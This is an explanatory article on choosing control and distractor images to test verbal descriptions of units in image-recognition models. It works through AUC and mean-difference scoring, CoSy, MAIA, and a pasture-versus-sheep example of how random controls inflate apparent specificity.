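# Choosing control and distractor images for testing hypotheses about vision units

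## Vision units, their descriptions and why a test needs control images

An image-recognition model turns a picture into numbers over many steps, and researchers who want to know how the model works often try to describe in words what one of those numbers represents. They may report that a particular neuron "detects sheep", or curves, or dog faces. To test such a report, they compare the neuron's responses to pictures of the named thing with its responses to pictures of something else, called control images. The choice of control images can decide the outcome. For example, photographs of sheep usually contain pasture, so a neuron that responds to green pasture will look like a sheep detector if the control images are random photographs of teapots and motorways.

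### Units and activations

A unit is the part of the model under study. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it as anything that produces a single number for each input. Examples include a neuron, a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons), and a classifier's score for the class "sheep". A feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split a layer's activity into simpler components, is also a unit. The number a unit produces for an image is its activation on that image.

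Many vision models need one more step to get to a single number. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in the image, so the result is a grid of numbers, called a feature map. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, accordingly separate the neuron at one position from the channel, which is the whole grid. To reduce a channel to one number, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a procedure for scoring descriptions of units, take the plain average over a map $y$ of width $w$ and height $h$:

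$$\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{w\,h}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\sum_{l=1}^{h} y_{kl}$$

A two-by-two map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average, 2, as a map with the value 2 in all four cells. After averaging, a strong response to one small sheep in a corner can look the same as a weak response to the entire field.

Activations also have no natural scale, so an activation of 6 could be enormous for one unit and ordinary for another. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a unit in the InceptionV1 network whose value averages about −200 before the network sets negative numbers to zero, and is above zero in only 11 per cent of cases. An activation can be interpreted only by comparing it with the same unit's activations on other images, which is the most basic reason for having controls.

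### Where descriptions come from

A description is a short text meant to state what the unit responds to. To produce one, researchers usually run a large collection of photographs through the model and keep the few that activate the unit most. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) uses 15 images per unit, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20. A person or a program then has to name what these images have in common.

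When Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, needed human descriptions, they used phrases that three people had written for each unit after looking at its top image patches, and kept the most common phrase where people agreed. Hernandez and colleagues automated the step. Their program looks for the description $d$ that gives the highest value of

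$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of top images with the active regions marked. The first term favours text that a person would be likely to write about these images. The second, to which they gave a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2, penalises text that a person might write about almost any unit.

More recent systems give much of the work to general-purpose language models. The prompts in *AnyBottle* (2026) set up an agent that can retrieve a unit's top images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and read the activations. Each experiment uses one to three prompts or edits, and after 25 rounds the agent has to commit to a description. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) follows a similar loop. For instance, it changes the colour of a suit in a picture to see whether this affects the score. It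 then compares predicted with actual scores on newly generated images, and starts another round of testing if they disagree. Running experiments before settling on a description is an improvement on only describing the top images, but the experiments still need comparison images, which a person or the agent has to choose.

### Why a description is only a hypothesis

Suppose a hypothetical unit's fifteen top photographs all show sheep. The obvious description is "sheep", but the photographs probably also share short green grass, open sky, soft daylight and a woolly texture, and several may have a fence. These are co-occurring features, meaning backgrounds, textures, objects or styles that tend to appear with the described concept. Any of them could drive the unit, alone or in combination, and the top images fit all of these possibilities about equally well. Janelle Shane, on the blog AI Weirdness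 (2018), showed the same confusion between sheep and their surroundings in Microsoft's image-captioning service, which reported sheep in empty green landscapes and labelled sheep as cats once they were indoors. These examples are anecdotes about a whole system's output and give no error rate.

People and programs can describe the same unit differently. Zhou and colleagues report one unit that their human raters described as "horizontal lines" and their program as "crosswalk", and another that the raters called "windows" and the program labelled as a "chequered" texture. For the curve unit in InceptionV1, many of the strongest images are clocks. Cammarata and colleagues point out that someone could easily conclude that it detects clocks, since a single number per image does not identify which part of the image caused it. Sometimes neither obvious word is right because the unit responds to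 a combination. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that is active on grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby.

Even if everyone agreed on what the top images show, there would be a second problem, because those images cover only the extreme end of the unit's range. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that rating a description against those images alone doesn't test whether it fits weaker activations, or whether other images that match the description activate the unit. In an example from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, a unit activates on pets, and the test collection has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" matches all three images that activate the unit. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate it, show that "animal" is too broad.

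Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) state the claim in its strictest form in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They worked on language models, whose inputs are text, and took a description to mean that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs the description names. A description is therefore wrong if the neuron stays inactive on an input it covers or activates on one it does not. They tested 300 descriptions that had scored well under an earlier method. On average, the neurons activated on 64 per cent of the inputs that the descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the inputs that activated the neurons.

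Descriptions of vision units have a comparable record. Ji and colleagues generated images from descriptions and counted how many activated the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs did. For one unit in the ResNet-18 network, the top images had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but only 26 per cent of the generated beard images passed this threshold, compared with 98 per cent of the coat images. Across units of the larger ResNet-50, descriptions from six earlier methods averaged between 45 and 58 per cent. Ji and colleagues' own descriptions averaged about 86 per cent after they discarded those that scored below the initial mean, and 73 per cent without the check on generated images. A description written from top images is therefore a reasonable guess but quite often wrong, so it is sensible to treat it as the hypothesis under test.

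### The basic test

The test itself is short.

1. Make or collect target images, which show what the description names. For the hypothetical sheep unit, that could mean 50 pictures from a text-to-image generator with a prompt such as "a photo of a sheep".
2. Choose the control images.
3. Run both sets through the model and record the unit's activation on every image.
4. Compare the two sets of activations.

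Oikarinen, Yan and Weng recommend testing a description on different images from those used to write it, since a description will naturally fit the images it was based on. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ask for hypotheses that a stated result could refute, and for a meaningful baseline to compare examples with. To test "this unit detects sheep", a researcher would therefore decide, before running any images through the model, which controls should leave the unit inactive and what it would mean if they activated it.

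Kopf and colleagues use two numbers for the comparison in step 4. Write $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the activations on the $n$ control images and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ for those on the $m$ target images. One number is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly drawn target image activates the unit more than a randomly drawn control image:

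$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(a_i < b_j)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(a_i < b_j)$ equals 1 if the target activation is the higher of the pair and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 1 means that every target beats every control, and 0.5 is chance. The other number is the standardised mean difference, which Kopf and colleagues call MAD, for "mean activation difference". It is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the controls:

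$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Suppose three target images have activations 4, 6 and 8, and four control images have activations 1, 1, 1 and 5. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one target and one control. The target at 4 has a higher activation than three of the controls, and the targets at 6 and 8 have higher activations than all four. The target is higher in 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

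The targets average 6 and the controls average 2. The controls deviate from their average by −1, −1, −1 and 3. The squared deviations add up to 12, dividing by $n-1 = 3$ gives a variance of 4, and the square root gives a standard deviation of 2. The standardised mean difference is (6 − 2)/2 = 2, so the target average is two control standard deviations above the control average.

Extreme activations affect the two numbers differently. If the highest target activation were 80 instead of 8, the standardised mean difference would rise from 2 to 14, but the AUC would still be 11/12 because it depends only on which image in each pair has the higher activation.

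Both numbers depend on the controls as much as on the targets. In the toy example, one control scored 5, higher than one of the targets. If that control were an empty field, it would be the most informative image in the test, even though it lowers the score only slightly. If the researcher had sampled a fourth teapot instead, the AUC would probably have been a perfect 1.

### Three kinds of control image

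Random controls are images drawn without regard to the description, usually photographs from a validation set (images held back from the model's training). For the hypothetical sheep unit, a draw might include a parrot, a motorway and a teapot. Random controls can show whether the unit responds more strongly to the target images than to ordinary pictures. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using computer models of neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area of the macaque brain. Images generated from the descriptions pushed 96.1 per cent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, whereas random photographs did so for about 10 per cent. With a gap that wide, the descriptions clearly carry information about the neurons, but the comparison does not show which features in the generated images produced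 the strong responses.

Unrelated-prompt controls come from an image generator, like the targets, but their prompts have nothing to do with the description. For the sheep unit, the prompt could be "a photo of a typewriter on a desk". If the same generator makes both sets, these controls can rule out that the unit merely responds to the look of generated images. But they are no better than random photographs for testing whether the unit responds to sheep or to grass, because a picture of a typewriter on a desk contains no grass.

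A matched distractor, or near miss, resembles the target images in everything except the feature under test. For the sheep unit, it could be the same green field with the same fence and light but no sheep. Matched distractors can rule out a particular co-occurring feature, here the pasture, as the explanation for the response. Each tests only one rival explanation. An empty field can't show whether the unit would respond just as strongly to a goat, so testing that requires a picture of a goat in the same field. A picture of a sheep on a concrete floor tests whether the unit responds to a sheep without the pasture, and a crossed design includes both this kind of picture and the empty field.

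All of this concerns specificity, the degree to which a unit responds to the described concept and not to other things. Whether the concept is enough to activate the unit, and whether it is needed, are separate questions. A sheep is enough if an image of one on a bare studio floor activates the hypothetical unit. It is needed if painting the sheep out of the field makes the activation collapse. For a unit that responds only to sheep on grass, a sheep is needed but not enough. For a unit that responds equally to sheep and buses, a sheep is enough, but the unit is not specific to sheep.

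## Random photographs and unrelated prompts as controls

Most published tests of vision-unit descriptions use random controls or unrelated-prompt controls rather than matched distractors. These easier controls can reveal that a description is no better than an arbitrary one, but they often can't reveal that a description names an object when the unit actually responds to the object's usual background.

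### CoSy step by step

The best-known test with photographed controls is CoSy (short for "concept synthesis"), a scoring procedure by Kopf and colleagues. It scores descriptions from any method without a human judge. The following steps apply to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

1. Put the description into a prompt: "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
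2. Generate 50 target images with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available text-to-image model.
3. Take the ImageNet validation set as the controls. It has 50 photographs per class, so 50,000 in all.
4. Record the unit's activations on both sets, averaged over the map if the unit is a channel, and compute the AUC and the standardised mean difference.

With 50 targets and 50,000 controls, the AUC summarises 2.5 million target-control pairs. Only steps 1 and 2 depend on the description, and the controls are the same 50,000 photographs whether the description is "sheep", "pasture" or "typewriter".

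Kopf and colleagues chose the prompt by testing five wordings and two generators on 50 classes and measuring how closely the generated images resembled real photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors that a program can compare. The close-up prompt with SDXL scored highest, at 0.72, and "a painting of" scored 0.64. On Places365, a collection of scenes rather than objects, the plain "photo of" did best. The wording matters for the sheep problem because a close-up of a sheep probably leaves less room for grass than an ordinary photo does. The generator's random seed matters much less. Across six classes and ten seeds, the AUC for the correct class name averaged 0.998 and varied little.

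### A check with known answers

For most units nobody knows the correct description, so a score of 0.95 is hard to interpret by itself. Output units are an exception, because a classifier has one per class and training pushes the "coffee mug" unit to respond to coffee mugs, which makes the class name the correct description. Kopf and colleagues took 50 output units from each of four ImageNet networks and scored each unit with its true class name and with a class name drawn at random. In an appendix they repeated the test after removing photographs of the target class from the controls.

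| Network | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | AUC, random name, target class removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

True names scored almost perfectly and random names scored near chance in all four networks and both runs. The procedure therefore reliably separates a correct description from an arbitrary one when the controls are random photographs.

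Removing the target class from the controls hardly affects the AUC. Fifty photographs of coffee mugs make up only 0.1 per cent of the controls, so removing them can't shift the AUC by more than about 0.001. The averages for random names changed by more than that, presumably because the second run drew different names.

The standardised mean difference is more sensitive. For ViT-B/16 it rose from 13.1 to 14.7 for the true names. A rough calculation accounts for most of the rise. If the removed photographs activated the unit as strongly as the generated ones, they lay about 13 standard deviations above the control average and would have contributed about 17 per cent of the controls' variance (0.001 × 13² ≈ 0.17). Removing them would shrink the standard deviation by about 9 per cent and raise the score to about 14.4.

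The AUC for random names also varied widely around the averages in the table, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.24 across units. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, about one random name in six would score above 0.7. An AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is therefore weak evidence for its description.

The choice of wrong answers is a more serious limit. A class name drawn at random usually has nothing to do with the target, so the experiment compares "coffee mug" with something like "submarine". It doesn't include descriptions that are wrong but close, such as "saucer" or "café table". The check therefore doesn't measure how often a description of the usual background would also score 0.98.

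### Scores near the ceiling

Random controls have exposed some failures in methods for describing hidden units. Kopf and colleagues compared three such methods on 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting entry from a long word list, had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks the dataset label whose images the unit's activations best separate from other images, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, the captioning program by Hernandez and colleagues, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, which is not much better than a random name.

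MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues point out that such phrases are too vague for an image generator to depict well. Some of the low scores may reflect poor target images, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the description was wrong.

By 2026 the best method had little room left for improvement on this benchmark. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that runs a language model and an image generator in a loop. It starts from a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model proposes a new phrase, SDXL draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the phrase's score. After ten rounds the language model adds one summarising phrase, and the program returns the phrase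 with the highest score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the search on 100 units in each of six combinations of network and training data. The average CoSy AUC of its descriptions ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across the combinations. The overall average was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the three older methods they tested.

When averages are this close to 1, the AUC no longer distinguishes a good description from a better one. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the AUC often saturates, which is one reason they use average activation to guide their search. For the hypothetical sheep unit, "sheep", "sheep on grass" and "green pasture" might all score above 0.95 against random photographs, although they are different hypotheses about the unit.

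The scores for one real unit, in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, show how much detail the AUC leaves out. The search selected "weightlifting", which had an average activation of 1.46. "Pool table" reached 0.88, "barbell" 0.62 and "bar" only 0.10. Pictures of weightlifting normally show a person and a gym as well as a barbell, and pictures of barbells produced less than half the activation. The person, the room or the combination could account for the rest. Comparing weightlifting with 50,000 random photographs can't distinguish between these explanations, but a picture of the same gym with nobody lifting could at least rule one out.

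Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a test without generated images, partly because neither of CoSy's two scores passes all of Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's sanity checks. They used SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, to predict each unit's activation on the validation photographs from the description alone. Then they correlated the predictions with the real activations. The average correlations were about 0.03 to 0.08, for the same descriptions that had AUCs of 0.93 or more.

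SigLIP's ratings are only a rough predictor, which probably lowers the correlations. Even so, a unit can respond strongly to generated pictures of what a description names, and the description may still explain very little of the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) also uses random negatives to validate features, in models that take both images and text. GPT-4o-mini writes a description from up to five of a feature's strongest examples. It then sees held-out examples that activate the feature, mixed with random pairs of images and questions, and marks the ones that fit the description. Its F1 score is high only if it marks most of the activating examples and few of the random pairs.

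One feature in that work, described as active for "facing direction relations", scored 0.8. A random question about a photograph probably has nothing to do with which way an object faces, so the score can't show whether the feature tracks facing in particular or spatial relations in general. Distinguishing the two would require negatives with other spatial relations, such as one object standing beside another. Batra and colleagues treat these scores as a qualitative extra, and their main evidence comes from removing features from the model and measuring which abilities get worse.

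### Neutral prompts in MAIA's evaluation

Controls can also come from an image generator. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) used generated controls to evaluate MAIA, an agent built on the vision-language model GPT-4V. The naming agent in *AnyBottle* is an open-source version of MAIA and runs the same kind of experiments.

The evaluation covered 100 units from each of three networks. MAIA and MILAN described all of them, and human experts with access to MAIA's tools described a quarter.

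1. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven "positive" prompts and seven "neutral" ones. For "intricate masks", the positive prompts included a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones included a red bus and a field of flowers.
2. The prompts from all three sources went into one pool, which made 42 per unit.
3. Another instance of GPT-4 matched each description with the seven prompts most likely to fit it and the seven least likely to.
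4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, drew the pictures, and the researchers compared the unit's average activation on the two groups.

Step 3 makes the controls even easier, because the prompts least likely to fit a description are those furthest from it. Even if a rival description of the hypothetical sheep unit had added "an empty green pasture" to the pool, GPT-4 would probably still choose the red bus as a neutral prompt for "sheep". Rott Shaham and colleagues say that the method mainly discriminates between labelling procedures and is informative only if those procedures supply relevant prompts.

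The table gives average activations on positive and neutral images for selected layers. The human column covers fewer units than the other two.

| Layer | MILAN, positive / neutral | MAIA, positive / neutral | Human experts, positive / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first block | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, fourth block | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
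| CLIP ResNet-50, first block | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, fourth block | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

In the late layers, positive images activated the units far more than neutral ones, and MAIA's descriptions produced a wider gap than MILAN's. In the early layers, the gap almost disappeared, and for the human descriptions it reversed. These failures are more informative than the successes, because activating a unit more than an unrelated image does, such as one of a red bus, is an easy test. When a description's positive images fail it, it is probably because either the description is wrong or the generated images don't show what it names.

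MILAN looks better here than under CoSy. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the prompts may also have helped. GPT-4 turned MILAN's vague phrases into concrete scenes, and it could match those phrases with prompts it had written for MAIA's or the experts' descriptions. A comparison of description methods therefore depends on both the controls and how the target images are produced.

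Seven images per group is also a small number, so one mistake by the generator makes a seventh of the group misleading. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion sometimes attached a property to the wrong object. Averaging over many units reduces the effect of such mistakes, but a conclusion about one unit, based on 14 images, is still sensitive to them.

MAIA has a similar weakness while it is forming a description. It sometimes generates one image that activates the unit more than any photograph did, then stops experimenting and describes that image. In one case, this produced an overly specific description based on a single underwater picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. As a partial safeguard, MAIA can get descriptions of the images from a new instance of GPT-4V that has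 not been given the current hypothesis.

Confirmation bias is partly a problem of choosing controls. If ten pictures of sheep have already activated a unit, an eleventh adds very little evidence that it detects sheep, but a single picture of an empty field could show that this description is wrong if it activates the unit too.

MAIA can make harder comparisons when the task requires them. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each shown mostly against one type of background, and changed the pairings in the test pictures. They asked MAIA which of 50 units responded to a breed regardless of its background, and MAIA often tried all four breeds in several environments.

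A simple classifier that used only the 22 units MAIA approved identified 83.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original network and 75.7 per cent for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. The controls MAIA used to investigate these units were thus more demanding than the neutral prompts Rott Shaham and colleagues used to grade its descriptions.

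*AnyBottle* goes further by instructing the agent to test whether a concept depends on its surrounding scene, for instance by cropping the picture to the object or to the background. Stammer, Rao and their co-authors still list verifying the resulting names as future work.

### Units with known selectivity

Output units provide an answer key only for class names. To get one for more complicated behaviour, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons. Each uses Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects named in a text, and SAM, a program that outlines them. The neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the named thing is present. The neurons follow one of three rules:

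- A single-concept neuron responds to one thing, such as stripes.
- An either-or neuron responds to each of two things, such as trains or musical instruments.
- A conditional neuron responds to one thing only if another is also present, such as a dog only if there is a leash.

Human judges saw the true rule and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the rule better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 per cent of trials and to the human experts' in 53 per cent. They preferred the experts' description to MILAN's in 83 per cent.

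One of the conditional neurons responds to a horse only if there is grass in the picture. This is very close to the sheep-and-pasture problem, except that the neuron's rule is known. If a method described this neuron as "horse", the description would score almost perfectly despite omitting half of the rule, because most generated pictures of horses would probably include grass and few random photographs would show a horse on grass. Neutral prompts such as a red bus wouldn't reveal the omission either, but a horse on bare sand would, because the neuron should stay inactive.

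Testing an either-or neuron requires a different kind of control. If the description of the train-or-instrument neuron is just "trains", a picture of empty railway tracks won't show that the description leaves out instruments. The researcher needs a picture of an instrument but has no particular reason to think of one. A large random collection could help because it may contain a guitar or a piano by chance.

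Synthetic neurons can represent only what the detector can find, so they exclude units that respond to edges or to the radial pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share. Rott Shaham and colleagues also checked by hand that the programs could find every concept on the list. Real units are likely to be messier, so success on synthetic neurons is best seen as a minimum requirement.

### Generated targets against photographed controls

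In CoSy the target images are generated and the controls are photographs, so the two sets differ in more than their subject. Generated images may have smoother surfaces, more dramatic light or a more central subject. If a unit responds to any of these, almost every description of it would get a high score.

Kopf and colleagues looked for this problem in the output units of their four networks. For 50 classes per network, they compared each unit's activations on generated images and on real photographs of the same class. The generated images produced slightly higher activations in the median, but the difference was small compared with its variation across classes. For the "coffee mug" unit in ResNet-18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

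The results for random class names also suggest that output units don't respond to the generated look in general. Those targets were generated too, and the controls were photographs, so such a response would have pushed the scores well above 0.5. They averaged between 0.44 and 0.52. This is good evidence about output units but weaker evidence about hidden units, some of which may respond mainly to blur, lighting or texture.

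Generated images are also less varied than photographs. The SDXL images from the close-up prompt had an average CLIP similarity of 0.89 with other images of the same class, compared with 0.72 between generated images and real photographs. Fifty generated images of sheep may therefore be a few variations on one picture, possibly with the same green field in each background. Zaigrajew and colleagues vary the camera angle and lighting in their search prompts to get more diverse images, but they don't deliberately vary the background.

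The generator used to find a description can also differ from the one used to test it. The search by Zaigrajew and colleagues normally uses SDXL, as does CoSy, so the search might favour phrases that happen to suit SDXL's style. When they used FLUX.1 for the search instead and tested the results on CoSy, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, with a drop for all six combinations of network and training data. The average standardised mean difference fell from 3.71 to 3.41. The two versions scored practically the same on the correlation test, which uses no generated images.

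Part of the original score thus came from using the same generator twice. The effect is too small to change the ranking, since the best older method scored 0.84. But 0.02 is substantial when the average is only 0.05 below a perfect score, and small differences between leading methods on this benchmark deserve some caution.

When the target images are generated, using controls generated from unrelated prompts removes the mismatch that photographed controls would introduce, as long as both sets use the same generator, settings and prompt wording apart from the subject.

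One version of the hypothetical sheep unit doesn't respond to sheep. Its activation starts at 0 and increases by 2 if the image is generated and by 5 if it shows pasture.

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a typewriter | 0 |
| Generated picture of a typewriter | 2 |
| Generated picture of a sheep in a pasture | 7 |
| Generated picture of an empty pasture | 7 |

The sheep picture has an advantage of 7 over the photograph, of which 2 comes from the generator. Its advantage over the generated typewriter is 5, because both images include the generator's contribution. That 5 comes entirely from the pasture, but the researcher would still credit it to the sheep. Only the comparison with the empty pasture removes the advantage.

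Real units may not add up their inputs this neatly, but in general a control can cancel only the features it shares with the target.

Comparing photographs and generated pictures of the same ordinary subjects, as with the two typewriter images, gives a direct estimate of how strongly the unit responds to the look of generated images. Researchers who want to keep photographs as their main controls could add a small set of such pairs.

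### Why random photographs are still worth using

Random photographs require little computation because a researcher can run the validation set through the network once and store the activations of every unit. Each new description then needs only its own target images, but generating these is the slow part. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three data-centre graphics processors to generate 50 images for each of three prompts. In the search by Zaigrajew and colleagues, image generation takes up 88 per cent of the computing time. Generating distractors for each description would add to that time, although one set of unrelated-prompt controls can also serve many units.

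A shared control set also makes results easier to compare between papers. Anyone can score a new method against the same 50,000 photographs, so readers needn't suspect that its inventors picked convenient ones. The rest of the set-up still has to match. On the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT averaged an AUC of 0.96 in the tests by Kopf and colleagues but 0.88 in those by Zaigrajew and colleagues, who used a different sample of units and restricted the method to its default vocabulary.

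Another advantage is that validation photographs resemble the data the network was built for, so they show how often a unit is active in ordinary use and what else activates it. If the hypothetical sheep unit also responds to shag carpets, a carefully matched set of empty fields can't reveal it, because nobody would have thought to include a carpet, whereas a collection of 50,000 photographs might contain several. A few carpets would hardly change the AUC, so the researcher also has to look at the control images with the highest activations.

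Random photographs are also a sensible first test because they are easy to get. If the unit doesn't respond more strongly to a description's target images than to random photographs, and the target images do show what the description names, the researcher can discard the description before making matched distractors.

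## How an easy control set inflates apparent specificity

A unit that responds to pasture can look like a sheep detector when the control images are random photographs. A simple model of a unit shows how large this error can get and which controls remove it.

### A model with two features

Let $C$ equal 1 if an image shows the described concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F$ do the same for one co-occurring feature. For the hypothetical sheep unit, $C$ stands for a sheep and $F$ for pasture. The model is

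$$\text{activation} = b_C\,C + b_F\,F + \varepsilon$$

Here $b_C$ is how much a sheep adds to the activation, and $b_F$ is how much pasture adds. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else in the image. We assume it has mean zero and the same spread in targets and controls.

The average of $C$ over a set of images is just the share of those images that show a sheep, and the same goes for $F$ and pasture. The average activation on the targets is therefore $b_C\,P(C\mid\text{target}) + b_F\,P(F\mid\text{target})$, with a matching expression for the controls. If every target shows a sheep and no control does, subtracting one average from the other leaves

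$$\text{mean difference} = b_C + b_F\,\big[P(F\mid\text{target}) - P(F\mid\text{control})\big]$$

The researcher wants to know $b_C$ but observes only the total. The pasture term disappears if the unit ignores pasture ($b_F = 0$) or if pasture is equally common in both sets. The researcher can bring about only the second condition, by choosing suitable controls.

When several features co-occur with sheep, each adds a term of the same form, and matching the controls on pasture removes only the pasture term. A term can also be negative. If green backgrounds suppressed a genuine sheep unit, random controls would make the correct description look worse than it is.

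### A unit that responds only to pasture

Suppose the hypothetical unit doesn't respond to sheep at all. In units of the noise's standard deviation, $b_C = 0$ and $b_F = 3$. Suppose also that pasture appears in 90 per cent of the sheep pictures and 5 per cent of the random controls, and that the noise is normally distributed. These numbers are invented.

The standardised mean difference takes three steps:

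1. The mean difference is 0 + 3 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 2.55.
2. The controls vary because of the noise, which has a variance of 1, and because a few of them show pasture, which adds 3² × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43. Their standard deviation is √1.43 ≈ 1.19.
3. The standardised mean difference is 2.55 / 1.19 ≈ 2.1.

The AUC depends on which images in each target-control pair show pasture. If only the target does, its activation is 3 higher on average. The difference between two noisy activations has a standard deviation of √2, so the target's activation is higher with probability Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both images or neither show pasture, this probability is 0.5.

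| Pasture in target | Pasture in control | Share of pairs | Chance that the target is higher | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.983 | 0.8405 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| No | No | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.0475 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.0001 |

The contributions add up to an AUC of 0.91. A unit whose activation does not depend on sheep therefore has this AUC and a standardised mean difference of 2.1 for the description "sheep".

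Now suppose the researcher picks a control set in which 90 per cent of the images show pasture. The mean difference becomes 3 × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0, so the standardised mean difference is 0 too. Only the target has pasture in 9 per cent of pairs, and only the control does in another 9 per cent, so these pairs cancel out and the AUC is 0.50.

The next table compares the pasture-only unit with a genuine sheep unit, for which $b_C = 2$ and $b_F = 0$.

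| Controls with pasture | Pasture-only unit: AUC | Pasture-only unit: standardised difference | Sheep-only unit: AUC | Sheep-only unit: standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 2.1 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0.45 | −0.3 | 0.92 | 2.0 |

When 5 per cent of the controls show pasture, the two units score almost the same, and the pasture-only unit scores higher on one of the two measures. No threshold on either measure could tell the units apart. When 90 per cent of the controls show pasture, the difference is obvious. When all of them do, the pasture-only unit falls below chance, because a tenth of the sheep pictures lack pasture. That would be a small problem in practice, but it means that an AUC slightly below 0.5 needn't indicate that sheep suppress the unit.

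### The same effect in real measurements

Researchers can check the formula directly if they know how a network responds to each feature separately. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and in one dataset 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical bars were red.

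Recolouring each bar and changing nothing else showed that the true effect of colour on the network's output was 0.00, so the network did not use colour. But the average outputs for red bars and for green bars differed by 0.21.

The formula predicts nearly the same number. Colour is the described concept and orientation is the co-occurring feature. Colour itself has no effect, and changing the orientation moves the output by about 1. With equal numbers of both orientations, 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green bars are horizontal, so the prediction is 0 + 1 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20. A mild imbalance between the two sets produced an apparent colour effect, and the imbalance between sheep pictures and random photographs is likely to be much larger.

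The error also appeared in more realistic images. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a network to tell the two rooms apart. Across four datasets with different pairings of object and room, the plain difference exceeded the true effect by 0.10 to 0.19. For instance, it was 0.23 when the true effect was 0.13. The plain difference still had the right sign, because the object did influence the network in these cases.

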